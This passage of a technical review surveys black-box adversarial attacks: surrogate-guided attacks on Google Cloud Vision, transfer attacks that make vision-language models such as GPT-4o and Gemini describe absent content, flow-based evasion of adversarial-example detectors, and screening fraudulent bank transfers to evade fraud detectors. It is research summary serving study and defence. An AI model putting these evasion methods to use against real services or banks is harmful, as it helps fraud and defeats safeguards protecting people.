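*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) had already compared three such combinations on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Only starting the query search from the surrogates' examples was generally useful. An example that misleads the surrogate but not the target is often close to the target's boundary, so the search has less distance to cover. On ImageNet, the surrogates' examples alone got the chosen label 3.4 per cent of the time, and continuing the failed ones with queries brought the rate close to 100 per cent. On digits and CIFAR-10, starting from the surrogates' examples cut the mean number of queries against ordinary models by more than 75 per cent.

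Retraining the surrogates on the answers collected during the attack did not reliably help. Guiding the query search with the surrogate's gradient did not reliably help either, because that gradient was almost perpendicular to the target's, with a cosine close to zero. But by the arithmetic above, a cosine of only 0.01 in an image with 268,203 values is as useful as 50 queries, so even a gradient this poorly aligned could still save some queries.

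The attack in Park, Miller and McLaughlin's *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* did benefit from surrogate gradients, in the difficult case where the target returns only a label. It follows the surrogate's gradients until they stop helping, then estimates the direction from queries. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier it succeeded on 38.4 per cent of pictures within 100 queries, compared with 1.2 per cent for the query attack it builds on. At 1,000 queries the rates were 82.0 and 60.5 per cent, so the surrogate helps most when an attacker can make very few queries.

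### TREMBA: pretraining the search itself

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, took the first kind of hybrid further. Their attack, TREMBA, uses a pretrained generator, a network that produces perturbations. Its first half, the encoder, reduces a photograph to a short list of numbers $z$. Its second half, the decoder $D$, turns $z$ into a perturbation for the whole picture:

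$$d = \varepsilon \tanh\big(D(z)\big).$$

The value of $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Huang and Zhang trained the generator on 49,000 real ImageNet photographs to mislead four public classifiers at once. The trained decoder mostly produces perturbations likely to mislead other classifiers too. When the chosen label was "tench", a kind of fish, the perturbations contained patterns that looked like fish scales.

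In the online stage, the attacker starts with the encoder's output for the picture and applies the random-noise estimate to $z$ instead of to the pixels. Pretraining therefore supplies a good starting point and a much smaller space to search. TREMBA made VGG-19, a public classifier, label 98.5 per cent of pictures "tench", with an average of 853 queries. The same search on raw pixels succeeded for 94.9 per cent and needed an average of 12,283 queries.

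AutoZOOM, one of the comparison methods, also searches a smaller space, but its network learned only to compress and reproduce photographs. AutoZOOM succeeded on 25.8 per cent of pictures. So in this experiment, shrinking the search with a model of real photographs did not help by itself. Huang and Zhang's generator was useful because they had trained it against classifiers.

The Cloud Vision test used ten pictures, a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 500 queries, and counted any change of the top label as a success. The reported query averages count each failure as 500 queries, which favors the best method because it had no failures. The last column of the table gives the average for successes only. In the second row, the reported average of 114 covers two failures and seven successes, so $(2 \times 500 + 7q)/9 = 114$, and the average for successes, $q$, is about 4.

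| Method | What came from pretraining | Pictures misjudged, of 10 | Queries reported | Queries per misjudged picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Nothing | 7 | 245 | about 172 |
| Pixel search from a surrogate's example | Starting point | 7 | 114 | about 4 |
| Search steered by surrogate gradients | Direction | 5 | 324 | about 183 |
| Steered search from a surrogate's example | Both | 6 | 167 | about 1 |
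| AutoZOOM | Compression of photographs | 2 | 410 | about 95 |
| TREMBA | Starting point and search space | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The first two rows make the cleanest comparison because both methods succeeded on seven pictures. The one that started from a surrogate's example needed about 4 queries per picture instead of 172. Most of the saving came from the starting point, which any attacker with public classifiers can compute. TREMBA's advantage over the second method was two more successes. If its one failure used up the full 500 queries, its average over all ten pictures was about 57, not 8. The sample is also very small. A method that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would succeed on at least nine of ten pictures about once in twenty tries.

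### Twenty downloaded models and three queries

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, did no training of their own. They downloaded 20 classifiers of varied design that other people had pretrained on ImageNet, and looked for one perturbation that would mislead all of them:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\, L_i(x+d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

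$L_i$ is low when classifier $i$ gives the answer the attacker wants, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that classifier counts. The weights start out equal. If the first example fails, the attacker makes two new ones, one with a single classifier's weight raised and one with it lowered. The attacker sends both to the target and keeps whichever did better. The attacker uses queries only to find out which surrogates most resemble the target. In the 2023 survey's terms, this is the second kind of hybrid, except that it reweights the surrogates without changing their parameters.

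By Cai and colleagues' count, their method searches over 20 numbers and TREMBA searches over 1,568. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, their first example, made with equal weights, succeeded for 54 per cent of the pictures. Reweighting raised this to 96 per cent within 50 queries, with an average of 3.0 queries. They ran TREMBA with a limit of 500 queries, and it averaged 92 and succeeded less often.

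The next test used 100 pictures that Cloud Vision had labelled correctly and changed each pixel by at most 12 of 255 brightness levels. The attack changed the top label for 91 per cent of them, after an average of 2.9 queries. That average probably covers only the successes, because nine failures at the method's usual limit of 50 queries would bring the average over all 100 pictures to at least 4.5.

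The attacker needs a lot of computing for these attacks. Making one example with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a graphics card from 2018, so making the examples for 2.9 queries takes about 52 seconds. With four surrogates, an example took 2.4 seconds, but the attack succeeded less often.

### One submission and no search

By 2023 an attacker could skip the search. *StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) used a pure transfer attack, which sent each altered picture to Cloud Vision once and did not use the answers to adjust the attack.

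Liang and Xiao suspected that attacks often fail to transfer because they exploit the surrogate's reliance on style (colours, textures and lighting) rather than objects. They added a layer to the surrogate that randomly shifts the average and spread of its internal signals, mimicking a change of style. At every step they made ten such variants of the surrogate and looked for a perturbation that misled all of them and the original.

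With one surrogate, a ResNet-50 classifier pretrained on ImageNet, they altered 1,000 pictures and changed Cloud Vision's top label for 85.2 per cent of them. Without the style variants, the same attack succeeded on 75.6 per cent. They let each pixel change by up to 16 of 255 levels, a third more than Cai and colleagues allowed. This limit matters a lot on difficult targets. Against one classifier hardened by adversarial training, their strongest combination, which used three surrogates, succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time at 16 levels, 66.1 per cent at 8 and 29.1 per cent at 4.

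### Where the work went

The attackers reduced queries by moving work offline, where Google had no record of it. Huang and Zhang processed 49,000 photographs to train their generator, and Cai and colleagues ran 20 classifiers on every picture, but neither step sent anything to Cloud Vision. Unlike Papernot and colleagues' surrogates, which learned from the targets' answers, the generator and classifiers were ready before the first query, so a stateful detector would find almost nothing to compare.

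Queries remain useful to an attacker who wants a smaller change rather than a quicker attack. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate to rank the pixels by importance, then tests each one on the target with every combination of the largest allowed rise or fall in its three colour values. Each pixel has eight combinations, so a single pass over a 32 by 32 pixel picture takes up to 8,192 queries. The resulting changes affect fewer pixels and are harder to see.

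This use of pretraining also depends on other people publishing suitable models. Cai and colleagues list the need for varied surrogates as a limitation, which matters little for photographs but could matter for other tasks. The 2023 survey makes the same point about security-critical fields, where an attacker may find no public model and would have to gather data and train one.

### How far to trust the success rates

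The survey by Suya and colleagues also lists common mistakes in evaluating black-box attacks, and several of these mistakes apply to the Cloud Vision results.

The most basic mistake in comparing query counts is to compare attackers who have different resources. In one published comparison, an attack that used four surrogates needed 1,242 queries on average, while an attack that used none needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues had the second attack first try examples made with the same surrogates, it needed only 117. Huang and Zhang avoided this mistake by giving the main rivals of their attack, TREMBA, the same surrogates. But TREMBA's 8 queries in 2019 can't be fairly compared with the 2.9 that Cai and colleagues reported in 2022. Cai and colleagues used five times as many surrogates and different pictures, and they took TREMBA's published figure instead of running it against Google Cloud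 Vision again.

Another mistake is to test only easy goals. All three later studies counted any change in Cloud Vision's top label as a success. The service has tens of thousands of labels, many close in meaning, so a change from "Snow" to "Winter" would count. Mao and colleagues instead checked whether the right label was still anywhere in the list, which probably explains part of the gap between the later studies' success rates and their 23 per cent for Google.

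Some services also mislabel many unaltered pictures. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports the accuracy of the Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei labelling services before and after transfer attacks. Their average accuracy was 60.3 per cent on unaltered pictures, and one attack from 2023 reduced it to 22.9 per cent. Counting every wrong label as a success would give that attack a success rate of 77 per cent, but the services already mislabelled about 40 per cent of the pictures before the attack.

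Evidence for targeted attacks on Cloud Vision is still limited. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows five altered pictures that all received the chosen label, including one identified as an American lobster with a confidence of 0.89. An older transfer method succeeded on one of the five. These pictures are illustrations, so they do not give a success rate.

The survey also criticises comparing attacks by the number of steps rather than by computing time. In its tests, giving one attack more steps raised its success rate from under 20 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and it still finished sooner than a rival that ran for only 40 steps. StyLess ran for the same 50 steps as its baseline but computed gradients for about eleven models at each step instead of one, so a baseline with equal computing time might have closed part of the 9.6-point gap. Published figures can also understate an attack. Suya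 and colleagues found that success against the target often keeps rising long after the surrogate has been misled, so an attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate fails gets worse results than necessary.

Another concern is the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's. Cloud Vision's training data are private, which makes this test more realistic than most, but the surrogates were trained on ImageNet and the test pictures came from ImageNet or similar collections. Suya and colleagues consider it most realistic for attackers to have plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, but they found almost no research on this situation.

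None of this undermines the main result, because Huang and Zhang ran both pixel searches against the same service with the same budget and changed only the starting point.

### Newer services and vision-language models

The Cloud Vision model behind those results is no longer the current one. *HAPI* (2022), which collected about 1.76 million predictions from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other providers, found that commercial services changed substantially between 2020 and 2022 and that several became less accurate on particular datasets. Google Cloud announced an improved label detection model on 23 August 2024, after all the studies from 2018 to 2023. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* also record a December 2024 update to Safe Search, a separate detection feature. The published success rates do not show whether the new models are harder to mislead.

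The same pattern has appeared on other services. *DP-TRAE* (2025) describes an attack that builds a perturbation on a surrogate model, then makes a limited number of queries. The attack is intended to help people protect their own photographs from automatic recognition. It changed the top three categories that Baidu's service returned for 92 per cent of 50 pictures, and the service misclassified many of them before the attack reached its query limit.

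Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Attackers again use public models as surrogates, but they usually try to make the model describe something specific that is not in the picture. In tests reported in *DarkLLM* (2026), one transfer method succeeded in this for 65 per cent of pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 34 per cent with its GPT-5-mini, and for 53 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The method succeeded less often against the newer model in both pairs, but GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-4o, and two pairs are not enough to establish a trend. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title gives a higher success rate, over 90 per cent, against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

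Transfer to these models depends heavily on how well the surrogates match them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones because the gap between surrogate and target is wider. It therefore used several surrogates and random variations of the input for every method it compared. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) reports a similar drop even between open models. Its attack succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time on average with full access to the model, but much less often when the examples had to transfer.

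Some models also resist attack for reasons that nobody has explained. In the targeted attacks of *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, rose steeply as the perturbation budget grew, but the rate against Phi-3.5-Vision, another open model, stayed at about 2 per cent at every budget.

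## AdvFlow: learning what normal images look like before changing one

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) pretrains a model to learn only what ordinary images look like, then searches for changes that an ordinary image could plausibly contain. The attacks on Cloud Vision instead started from models that had learned to mislead classifiers or to classify images. Biggio and colleagues had a similar aim to AdvFlow's in 2013, when they added a mimicry term to the attacker's objective. The AdvFlow experiments used research classifiers, not a live service.

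An attacker has a reason to want changes of this kind, because some defenders inspect each input before the classifier handles it.

### Detectors that judge one input at a time

Most detectors of adversarial examples assume that altered inputs follow a different statistical distribution from clean ones. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) gave an early argument for this assumption. If adversarial examples had the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would label them correctly. Since it mislabels them, the two distributions must differ, and a statistical test with enough samples should detect the difference.

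The maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference between two sets of data by looking for the function whose average differs most between them. Untouched test digits scored 0.105 against the training digits. Digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation of 0.275 scored 0.603. Digits from an attack that changed one pixel on average scored 0.1, so by this measure they looked no different from clean data. The test reliably detected the gradient-sign digits in batches of 50, but batches of 500 were not enough to detect the one-pixel changes.

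A test on batches cannot identify which photograph the marketplace should refuse. Grosse and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier with an extra "outlier" class for adversarial examples, so that it could detect them individually. On digits it caught more than 99.9 per cent of the gradient-sign examples at a perturbation of 0.3, and about 84 per cent of examples from a method that changes only a few pixels. Accuracy on legitimate digits fell from 99.2 per cent to between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent.

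However, their argument shows only that adversarial examples as a group differ from the training data. A single adversarial example may still lie in a region where clean images are common, and AdvFlow searches for such examples.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it against three later detectors, all of which examine the classifier's internal signals for one input at a time:

- LID, short for local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many directions the data spread in around the input. An altered image that has left the region of real images should have a higher count.
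- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the input's signals lie from those of the nearest class of clean images. A deviation counts for more if clean images rarely vary in that direction.
- Res-Flow replaces the bell curves of the Mahalanobis detector with a more flexible model of the signals.

### A network that gives every image a likelihood

AdvFlow's model of ordinary images is a normalizing flow, a neural network that runs in both directions. Forwards, it turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $x = f(z)$. Backwards, it turns any image into the one list that would have produced it. The numbers in $z$ follow independent standard bell curves, so their probability density is easy to compute, and the density of the image follows from it:

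$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for stretching. If the network spreads a small region of $z$ over twice the volume, the density there halves.

This is practical only if each layer is easy to reverse and its stretching is easy to compute. Dolatabadi and colleagues used Real NVP, a design that splits the numbers into two halves. Each layer scales and shifts the first half by amounts that depend on the second, then scales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the new first half. Running the layer backwards means undoing these two operations in reverse order, and the stretching is the product of the scale factors.

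Training adjusts the network to maximize the average log-likelihood of the clean images. It needs no labels or classifier, so an attacker can train one flow on a given kind of image and use it against any classifier of such images. TREMBA's generator, by contrast, learned from four classifiers.

### Why small steps inside the flow resemble clean data

Take two neighbouring pixels, and measure the brightness of each in standard deviations above or below its average. Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, so suppose their correlation in clean images is 0.9. A flow that has learned this could be

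$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.9\,z_1 + 0.44\,z_2.$$

If two pixels start at their average values, brightening both by one unit moves $z$ by about 1.03. Brightening one and darkening the other by one unit moves $z$ by about 4.4, and the flow gives the result a density roughly 11,000 times lower than when both are brightened. The two changes have the same size in all three usual norms, so a perturbation budget does not distinguish them, but a detector that has learned the correlation between the pixels can.

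Small random steps in $z$ therefore mostly produce changes of the first kind. For a whole image, Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that a small step $\delta_z$ changes the pixels by approximately

$$\delta \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,\delta_z.$$

The matrix of derivatives mixes the independent numbers in $\delta_z$, so the pixel changes depend on one another and on the image. In the paper's examples, the changes followed the outlines of the objects.

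AdvFlow is a query attack. It converts the original image into $z$, tries random variations near that point, and uses the target's scores to decide which way to move, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with noise on the pixels. The attack still limits how much each pixel can change. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020), a workshop paper that preceded AdvFlow, explains that the search can stay close to the original because the network is smooth and reversible, so neighbouring points in $z$ tend to give similar-looking images.

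### Detector scores and query counts

The researchers mainly compared AdvFlow with NATTACK, a query attack that also looks for a distribution of adversarial examples but has no model of real images. They attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained each detector on a tenth of the clean, noisy and adversarial images and scored it on the rest.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial image than to a random legitimate one. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. The third column shows results for an untrained flow with random weights.

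| Data and detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow, untrained flow | AdvFlow, pretrained flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LID | 78.7% | 84.4% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Res-Flow | 97.9% | 99.4% | 67.0% |
| SVHN, LID | 57.7% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 73.2% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| SVHN, Res-Flow | 69.7% | 74.9% | 64.7% |

The untrained flow is a good control because it uses the same search and network design. On CIFAR-10 it was easier to detect than NATTACK, so the large drop in the last column comes from what the flow learned about clean images. The evidence from SVHN is much weaker. The detectors did not work well there against NATTACK either. Pretraining lowered two of the scores by about 10 points compared with the untrained flow, but LID detected the pretrained version slightly better.

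The attack needed more queries to achieve this when the target was an ordinary classifier. The next table covers changes of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, with a limit of 10,000 queries. "Hardened" classifiers had gone through a fast form of adversarial training. The query figures are averages over the pictures on which all the compared attacks succeeded.

| Target | NATTACK success | AdvFlow success | NATTACK queries | AdvFlow queries |
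|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100% | 99.4% | 238 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 36.9% | 40.2% | 973 | 437 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.8% | 90.3% | 409 | 1,572 |
| SVHN, hardened | 35.4% | 41.5% | 1,243 | 526 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 99.5% | 95.6% | 604 | 1,501 |
| ImageNet, hardened | 34.0% | 57.2% | 2,171 | 382 |

AdvFlow needed two and a half to four times as many queries as NATTACK against ordinary classifiers. AutoZOOM's model of photographs did not speed up its search either. Against hardened classifiers, AdvFlow succeeded more often than NATTACK and needed fewer queries. Dolatabadi and colleagues think this is because AdvFlow's changes affect broader features of the picture, which hardened models rely on more.

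AdvFlow's lead is smaller in other comparisons. Bandits, a query attack that reuses information from earlier steps, succeeded on 50.8 per cent of pictures against the hardened ImageNet classifier, much closer to AdvFlow than NATTACK was. SimBA, which tests one direction at a time, needed fewer queries than AdvFlow on the hardened SVHN classifiers. The query averages also leave out pictures that were hard for any of the attacks. AdvFlow averaged 964 queries on the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, rather than 437, over what appear to be all of its successes. Its success rate there was still close to the 46.4 per cent that an attack with full access achieved.

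The flow and the classifier had been trained on the same images, which a real attacker could seldom arrange. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore trained a flow on 9,000 images that the CIFAR-10 classifier had never seen, and the success rates hardly changed. With a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with different categories, the attack succeeded on 98.7 per cent of images against the ordinary classifier, using an average of 1,198 queries instead of 950. These tests measured success and queries, so it is unclear whether a flow trained on somewhat different images would hide the changes equally well.

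### From "looks like clean data" to "cannot be detected"

An AUROC of 67 per cent is poor but better than guessing. If suspicion scores for clean and altered images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 15 per cent of altered images while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of legitimate ones. With an AUROC of 98 per cent, it would catch about 89 per cent at the same false-positive rate. AdvFlow therefore made these detectors nearly useless on CIFAR-10, although its images remained somewhat distinguishable from clean ones.

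The three detectors are also not fully independent tests, because Res-Flow is a generalisation of the Mahalanobis detector, and their scores for the pretrained attack differ by less than half a point. However, each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was tested against, an advantage that a real defender would often lack.

Likelihood is an unreliable guide to what is normal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that flows trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images, and they saw the same effect with several other pairs of datasets. Part of the explanation is the geometry of high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical $z$ drawn from the bell curves lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from the centre, but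 the density is highest at the centre, where almost no samples fall. An image quite unlike the training data can therefore have a high likelihood, and a defender who rejects only low-likelihood images would let it through.

AdvFlow avoids the worst of this problem by staying near a real image's own $z$ instead of looking for the highest likelihood, but the problem still affects how to interpret one of its results. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that AdvFlow's images stay much closer to the clean ones than NATTACK's do, measured in the flow's internal space. AdvFlow searched in that same space in small steps, so the result is weak evidence of how a different model would represent the images.

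A detector may also use signals that a flow does not reproduce. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) describes attacks based on generative models, which can produce new images. These attacks tend to make strong changes to fine detail and the salient parts of a picture, and weak changes to the background. This unevenness helps hide the changes from a detector designed to find uniform noise, but a defender can also train a detector to recognise it.

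In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) show how much a detector's score depends on the attack. They trained detectors on the frequency spectrum of single images, with 150 samples per attack. The AUROC was 0.96 for the Square Attack, which lays coloured squares over the picture, 0.63 for SimBA, and 0.50, or chance, for their own attack. Their attack blurred its estimate of the gradient and used a surrogate to choose where to make changes, but it had no model of clean images. An attacker can thus defeat a particular detector without a flow, though the 0.50 does not measure how detectors that use other features would perform.

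Detectors do worse against attackers who know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detection methods they examined by choosing an attack objective to suit each one. They concluded that properties thought to be inherent to adversarial examples are not. AdvFlow's scores come from a search that ignored the detectors. *AFLOW* (2023) reports that its flow-based attack is harder to detect than AdvFlow in most cases, using the same three detectors.

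### Diffusion models and current detectors

Researchers have since moved from flows to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) partly reverse this process for a given photograph. A pretrained Stable Diffusion model then rebuilds the picture, and they use the target's scores to adjust the last few steps. The model's remaining steps turn each adjustment into natural-looking image content.

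With at most 720 queries per picture, the average accuracy of eleven classifiers fell from 89.4 to 12.1 per cent. The best attack that used only surrogates lowered it to 17.7 per cent. On four hardened classifiers, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 9.6 per cent. These figures are not comparable with AdvFlow's, because Chen and colleagues set no limit on how much a pixel in the finished picture may change.

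The AdvFlow paper measured resemblance by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two collections of images. Unaltered pictures scored 57.8, AdvFlow's 59.6 and those from the best surrogate attack 72.0, where lower is better. Like the batch test of Grosse and colleagues, this measure applies to a collection, not to a single image. There was again a trade-off between resemblance and attack strength. Steering harder towards a wrong label cut the classifiers' average accuracy to 6.1 per cent but raised the distance to 67.4.

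Defenders can use the same kind of model. *FlowPure* (2025) trains a type of normalizing flow to remove adversarial changes before classification, and includes a preliminary test of the flow as a detector.

Current single-input detectors do well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97 for two strong attacks that follow the gradient repeatedly or combine several methods, 0.89 for the Square Attack, and 0.88 for the one-step fast gradient sign method. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general descriptions and looks for unusual patterns in how well they match. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1 for attacks the detector had trained on, and stayed above 0.90 for attacks it had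 not seen.

When the attack also targeted the detector, the scores fell to between 77 and 86 per cent, compared with 62 to 68 per cent for LID and 64 to 77 per cent for the Mahalanobis detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) warns that detectors that look reliable against ordinary attacks often fail against attacks designed to evade them. Neither the vision-language tests nor the functional-attribution tests included an attack that models clean images, so they do not show how well these newer detectors would work against AdvFlow.

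Even the best results may be hard to use at scale. In one CIFAR-10 test against an ordinary attack, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught 92.9 per cent of altered images but also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of legitimate ones. At that rate, a service that receives a million legitimate photographs a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily.

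## Bank fraud detectors: training on genuine transactions first

Banks compare each payment with a record of what is normal for that customer. A €3,000 transfer to a new recipient is ordinary for a builder who pays suppliers, but strange for a pensioner who pays the same four bills every month. A thief who wants a fraudulent transfer to pass needs to know what normal payments look like, and genuine transactions are the obvious place to learn this.

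In 2020, Carminati, Santini and colleagues simulated such a thief in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. The simulated attacker trained a surrogate on 548,833 transfers made by 53,243 customers in 2012 and 2013, then used it to screen fraudulent transfers before submitting any. The target detectors learned from 470,801 transfers made by 58,481 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. Both sets were anonymised records of real transfers from one banking group, and the study involved no live bank.

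### Why a payment is unlike a picture

An attacker can change any pixel of a photograph without touching the others, but a bank transfer has only a few fields. The recipient has to be an account that the thief can empty, so the thief can vary little besides the amount and the time.

The bank's software then combines the new transfer with the customer's earlier ones to calculate their number, total and average over the past hour, day and month, and checks whether the recipient is new. The detector classifies these aggregated features, which the thief can influence only indirectly.

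The features are arithmetically related. Suppose a customer has made nine transfers this month, totalling €1,800. A tenth transfer of €1,000 brings the total to €2,800 and the average to €280. An image-style attack, which changes each number independently, might find that the detector accepts a record with ten transfers, a total of €2,800 and an average of €200. No transfer can produce that record, because ten transfers averaging €200 total €2,000.

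Carminati and colleagues also tested image-style attacks under the generous assumption that an insider could write the finished record straight into the bank's system. Two gradient-based methods misled a neural network 99.3 and 98.2 per cent of the time. Only 16.1 per cent of the same records passed a random forest trained on the same data, and the changes to the records had been large. A third method succeeded 12 per cent of the time against the network and 9.3 per cent against the forest. By contrast, *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that gradient-based attacks on card transactions stayed effective against models that have no gradient.

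These failures do not make the detectors safe, because an attacker can build the rules into the search. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on loan records from the US company Lending Club. An attack that ignored the rules left an average of 3.7 altered records that were valid and changed the model's answer, once the impossible records were discarded. When the attack respected the main arithmetic rule throughout and altered only fields within the borrower's control, the average rose to 2,832.3 with the same perturbation budget.

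On a dataset of online card payments, requiring valid values produced more workable attacks, while limiting the attacker to fields they could really change produced fewer. The second restriction is the useful one for a bank, since a thief cannot change the customer's transaction history.

### Screening frauds on a home-made detector

The simulated attacker needs a set of bank transactions, about a month of the victim's own transfers (18 on average in these data), and the ability to make transfers from the victim's account. Carminati and colleagues consider the set of bank transactions the hardest to get, because banks rarely release such data. Malware on the victim's device could obtain the other two.

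The attacker trains a surrogate fraud detector, which the researchers call an oracle, on the set of transactions. Training also requires examples of fraud. The bank's data contained none, so the researchers worked with its experts to create artificial frauds, about 1 per cent of the total, and added them to the training data. For each planned theft, the surrogate scores a candidate transfer together with the victim's history. The attacker discards any transfer that the surrogate labels as fraud and submits the rest.

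This attack has no probing stage, since every transfer that reaches the bank is a real attempt at theft. It also has no original input that the altered one must resemble, so a "small" change here means a small departure from the customer's habits.

The targets were six detectors:

- a random forest
- a neural network
- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last
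- logistic regression
- an active-learning system, which combines an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback
- Banksealer, a system in use at the bank

Each detector flagged the 1 per cent of transactions that it scored as most suspicious, because a bank's staff can check about that many.

The researchers tried three plans, each with 1,600 intended thefts: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. The surrogate rejected 30 to 50 per cent of the intended thefts. The next table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the target and had only the older data. The first number in each cell is the evasion rate, the percentage of submitted transfers that the detector passed. The second is the attack detection rate, the percentage of victims for whom the detector flagged at least one transfer.

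| Detector | 20 planned per victim | 10 planned | 5 planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63 / 93 | 60 / 84 | 62 / 68 |
| Neural network | 85 / 44 | 89 / 27 | 88 / 22 |
| XGBoost | 80 / 69 | 84 / 49 | 87 / 26 |
| Logistic regression | 100 / 0 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 5 |
| Active learning | 54 / 100 | 71 / 83 | 84 / 36 |
| Banksealer | 95 / 6 | 81 / 20 | 75 / 26 |

Some of these detectors were already poor. Logistic regression caught 46.2 per cent of ordinary artificial frauds and Banksealer caught 11.5 per cent, so their failure here reveals little about the attack. The researchers had kept the Banksealer settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mostly distrusted transfers from abroad. The random forest is a better test because it caught 96.2 per cent of ordinary frauds but only about 38 per cent of the screened ones.

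Some of the fall from 96 to 38 per cent may come from the kind of fraud rather than from the surrogate. The ordinary frauds followed different patterns from the three plans, and Carminati and colleagues do not report how the planned transfers would have fared without screening.

### What partial knowledge was worth

The researchers repeated the attack with three better-informed attackers. The first had the target's training data. The second had only the older data but knew which features the target used. The third knew everything about the target, so it could screen its transfers with an exact copy. Each cell again gives the evasion rate, then the attack detection rate.

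| Detector | What the attacker had | 20 planned | 10 planned | 5 planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Older data only | 63 / 93 | 60 / 84 | 62 / 68 |
| Random forest | Target's training data | 57 / 95 | 57 / 83 | 59 / 66 |
| Random forest | Older data and target's features | 65 / 92 | 52 / 93 | 65 / 66 |
| Neural network | Older data only | 85 / 44 | 89 / 27 | 88 / 22 |
| Neural network | Target's training data | 89 / 38 | 88 / 33 | 87 / 24 |
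| Neural network | Older data and target's features | 88 / 40 | 85 / 40 | 93 / 17 |
| Active learning | Older data only | 54 / 100 | 71 / 83 | 84 / 36 |
| Active learning | Target's training data | 45 / 97 | 65 / 77 | 78 / 45 |
| Active learning | Older data and target's features | 64 / 91 | 78 / 49 | 90 / 28 |
| All six | Everything | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Carminati and colleagues conclude that knowing more about a detector helped attackers little until they knew everything about it. This was true for the random forest, the neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression, where partial knowledge never raised the evasion rate by more than 6 points and often lowered it. The active-learning system was an exception, because knowing its features cut the detection rate for the middle plan from 83 to 49 per cent. Part of that drop came from a stricter surrogate, which let through about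 four transfers per victim instead of five.

The most likely reason for the small gains is that even the uninformed attacker had useful data. The older transactions came from the same bank as the newer ones, and spending habits had probably not changed much in a year or two. The study did not test an attacker who had only another bank's records, or one who had the training data and the features but not the algorithm.

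The last row of the table is true by construction, since any transfer that an exact copy accepts will pass the original. The fully informed attacker avoided detection by making fewer thefts, and against the random forest could submit only 31 to 39 per cent of the planned transfers. In the plan with five large transfers, this attacker stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen by the attacker who knew nothing.

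### Twelve chances to be caught

The random forest let through 62 or 63 per cent of transfers in both plans, but it caught 93 per cent of attacks in the 20-transfer plan and 68 per cent in the 5-transfer plan. The difference comes from how often the detector checked transfers from each victim's account.

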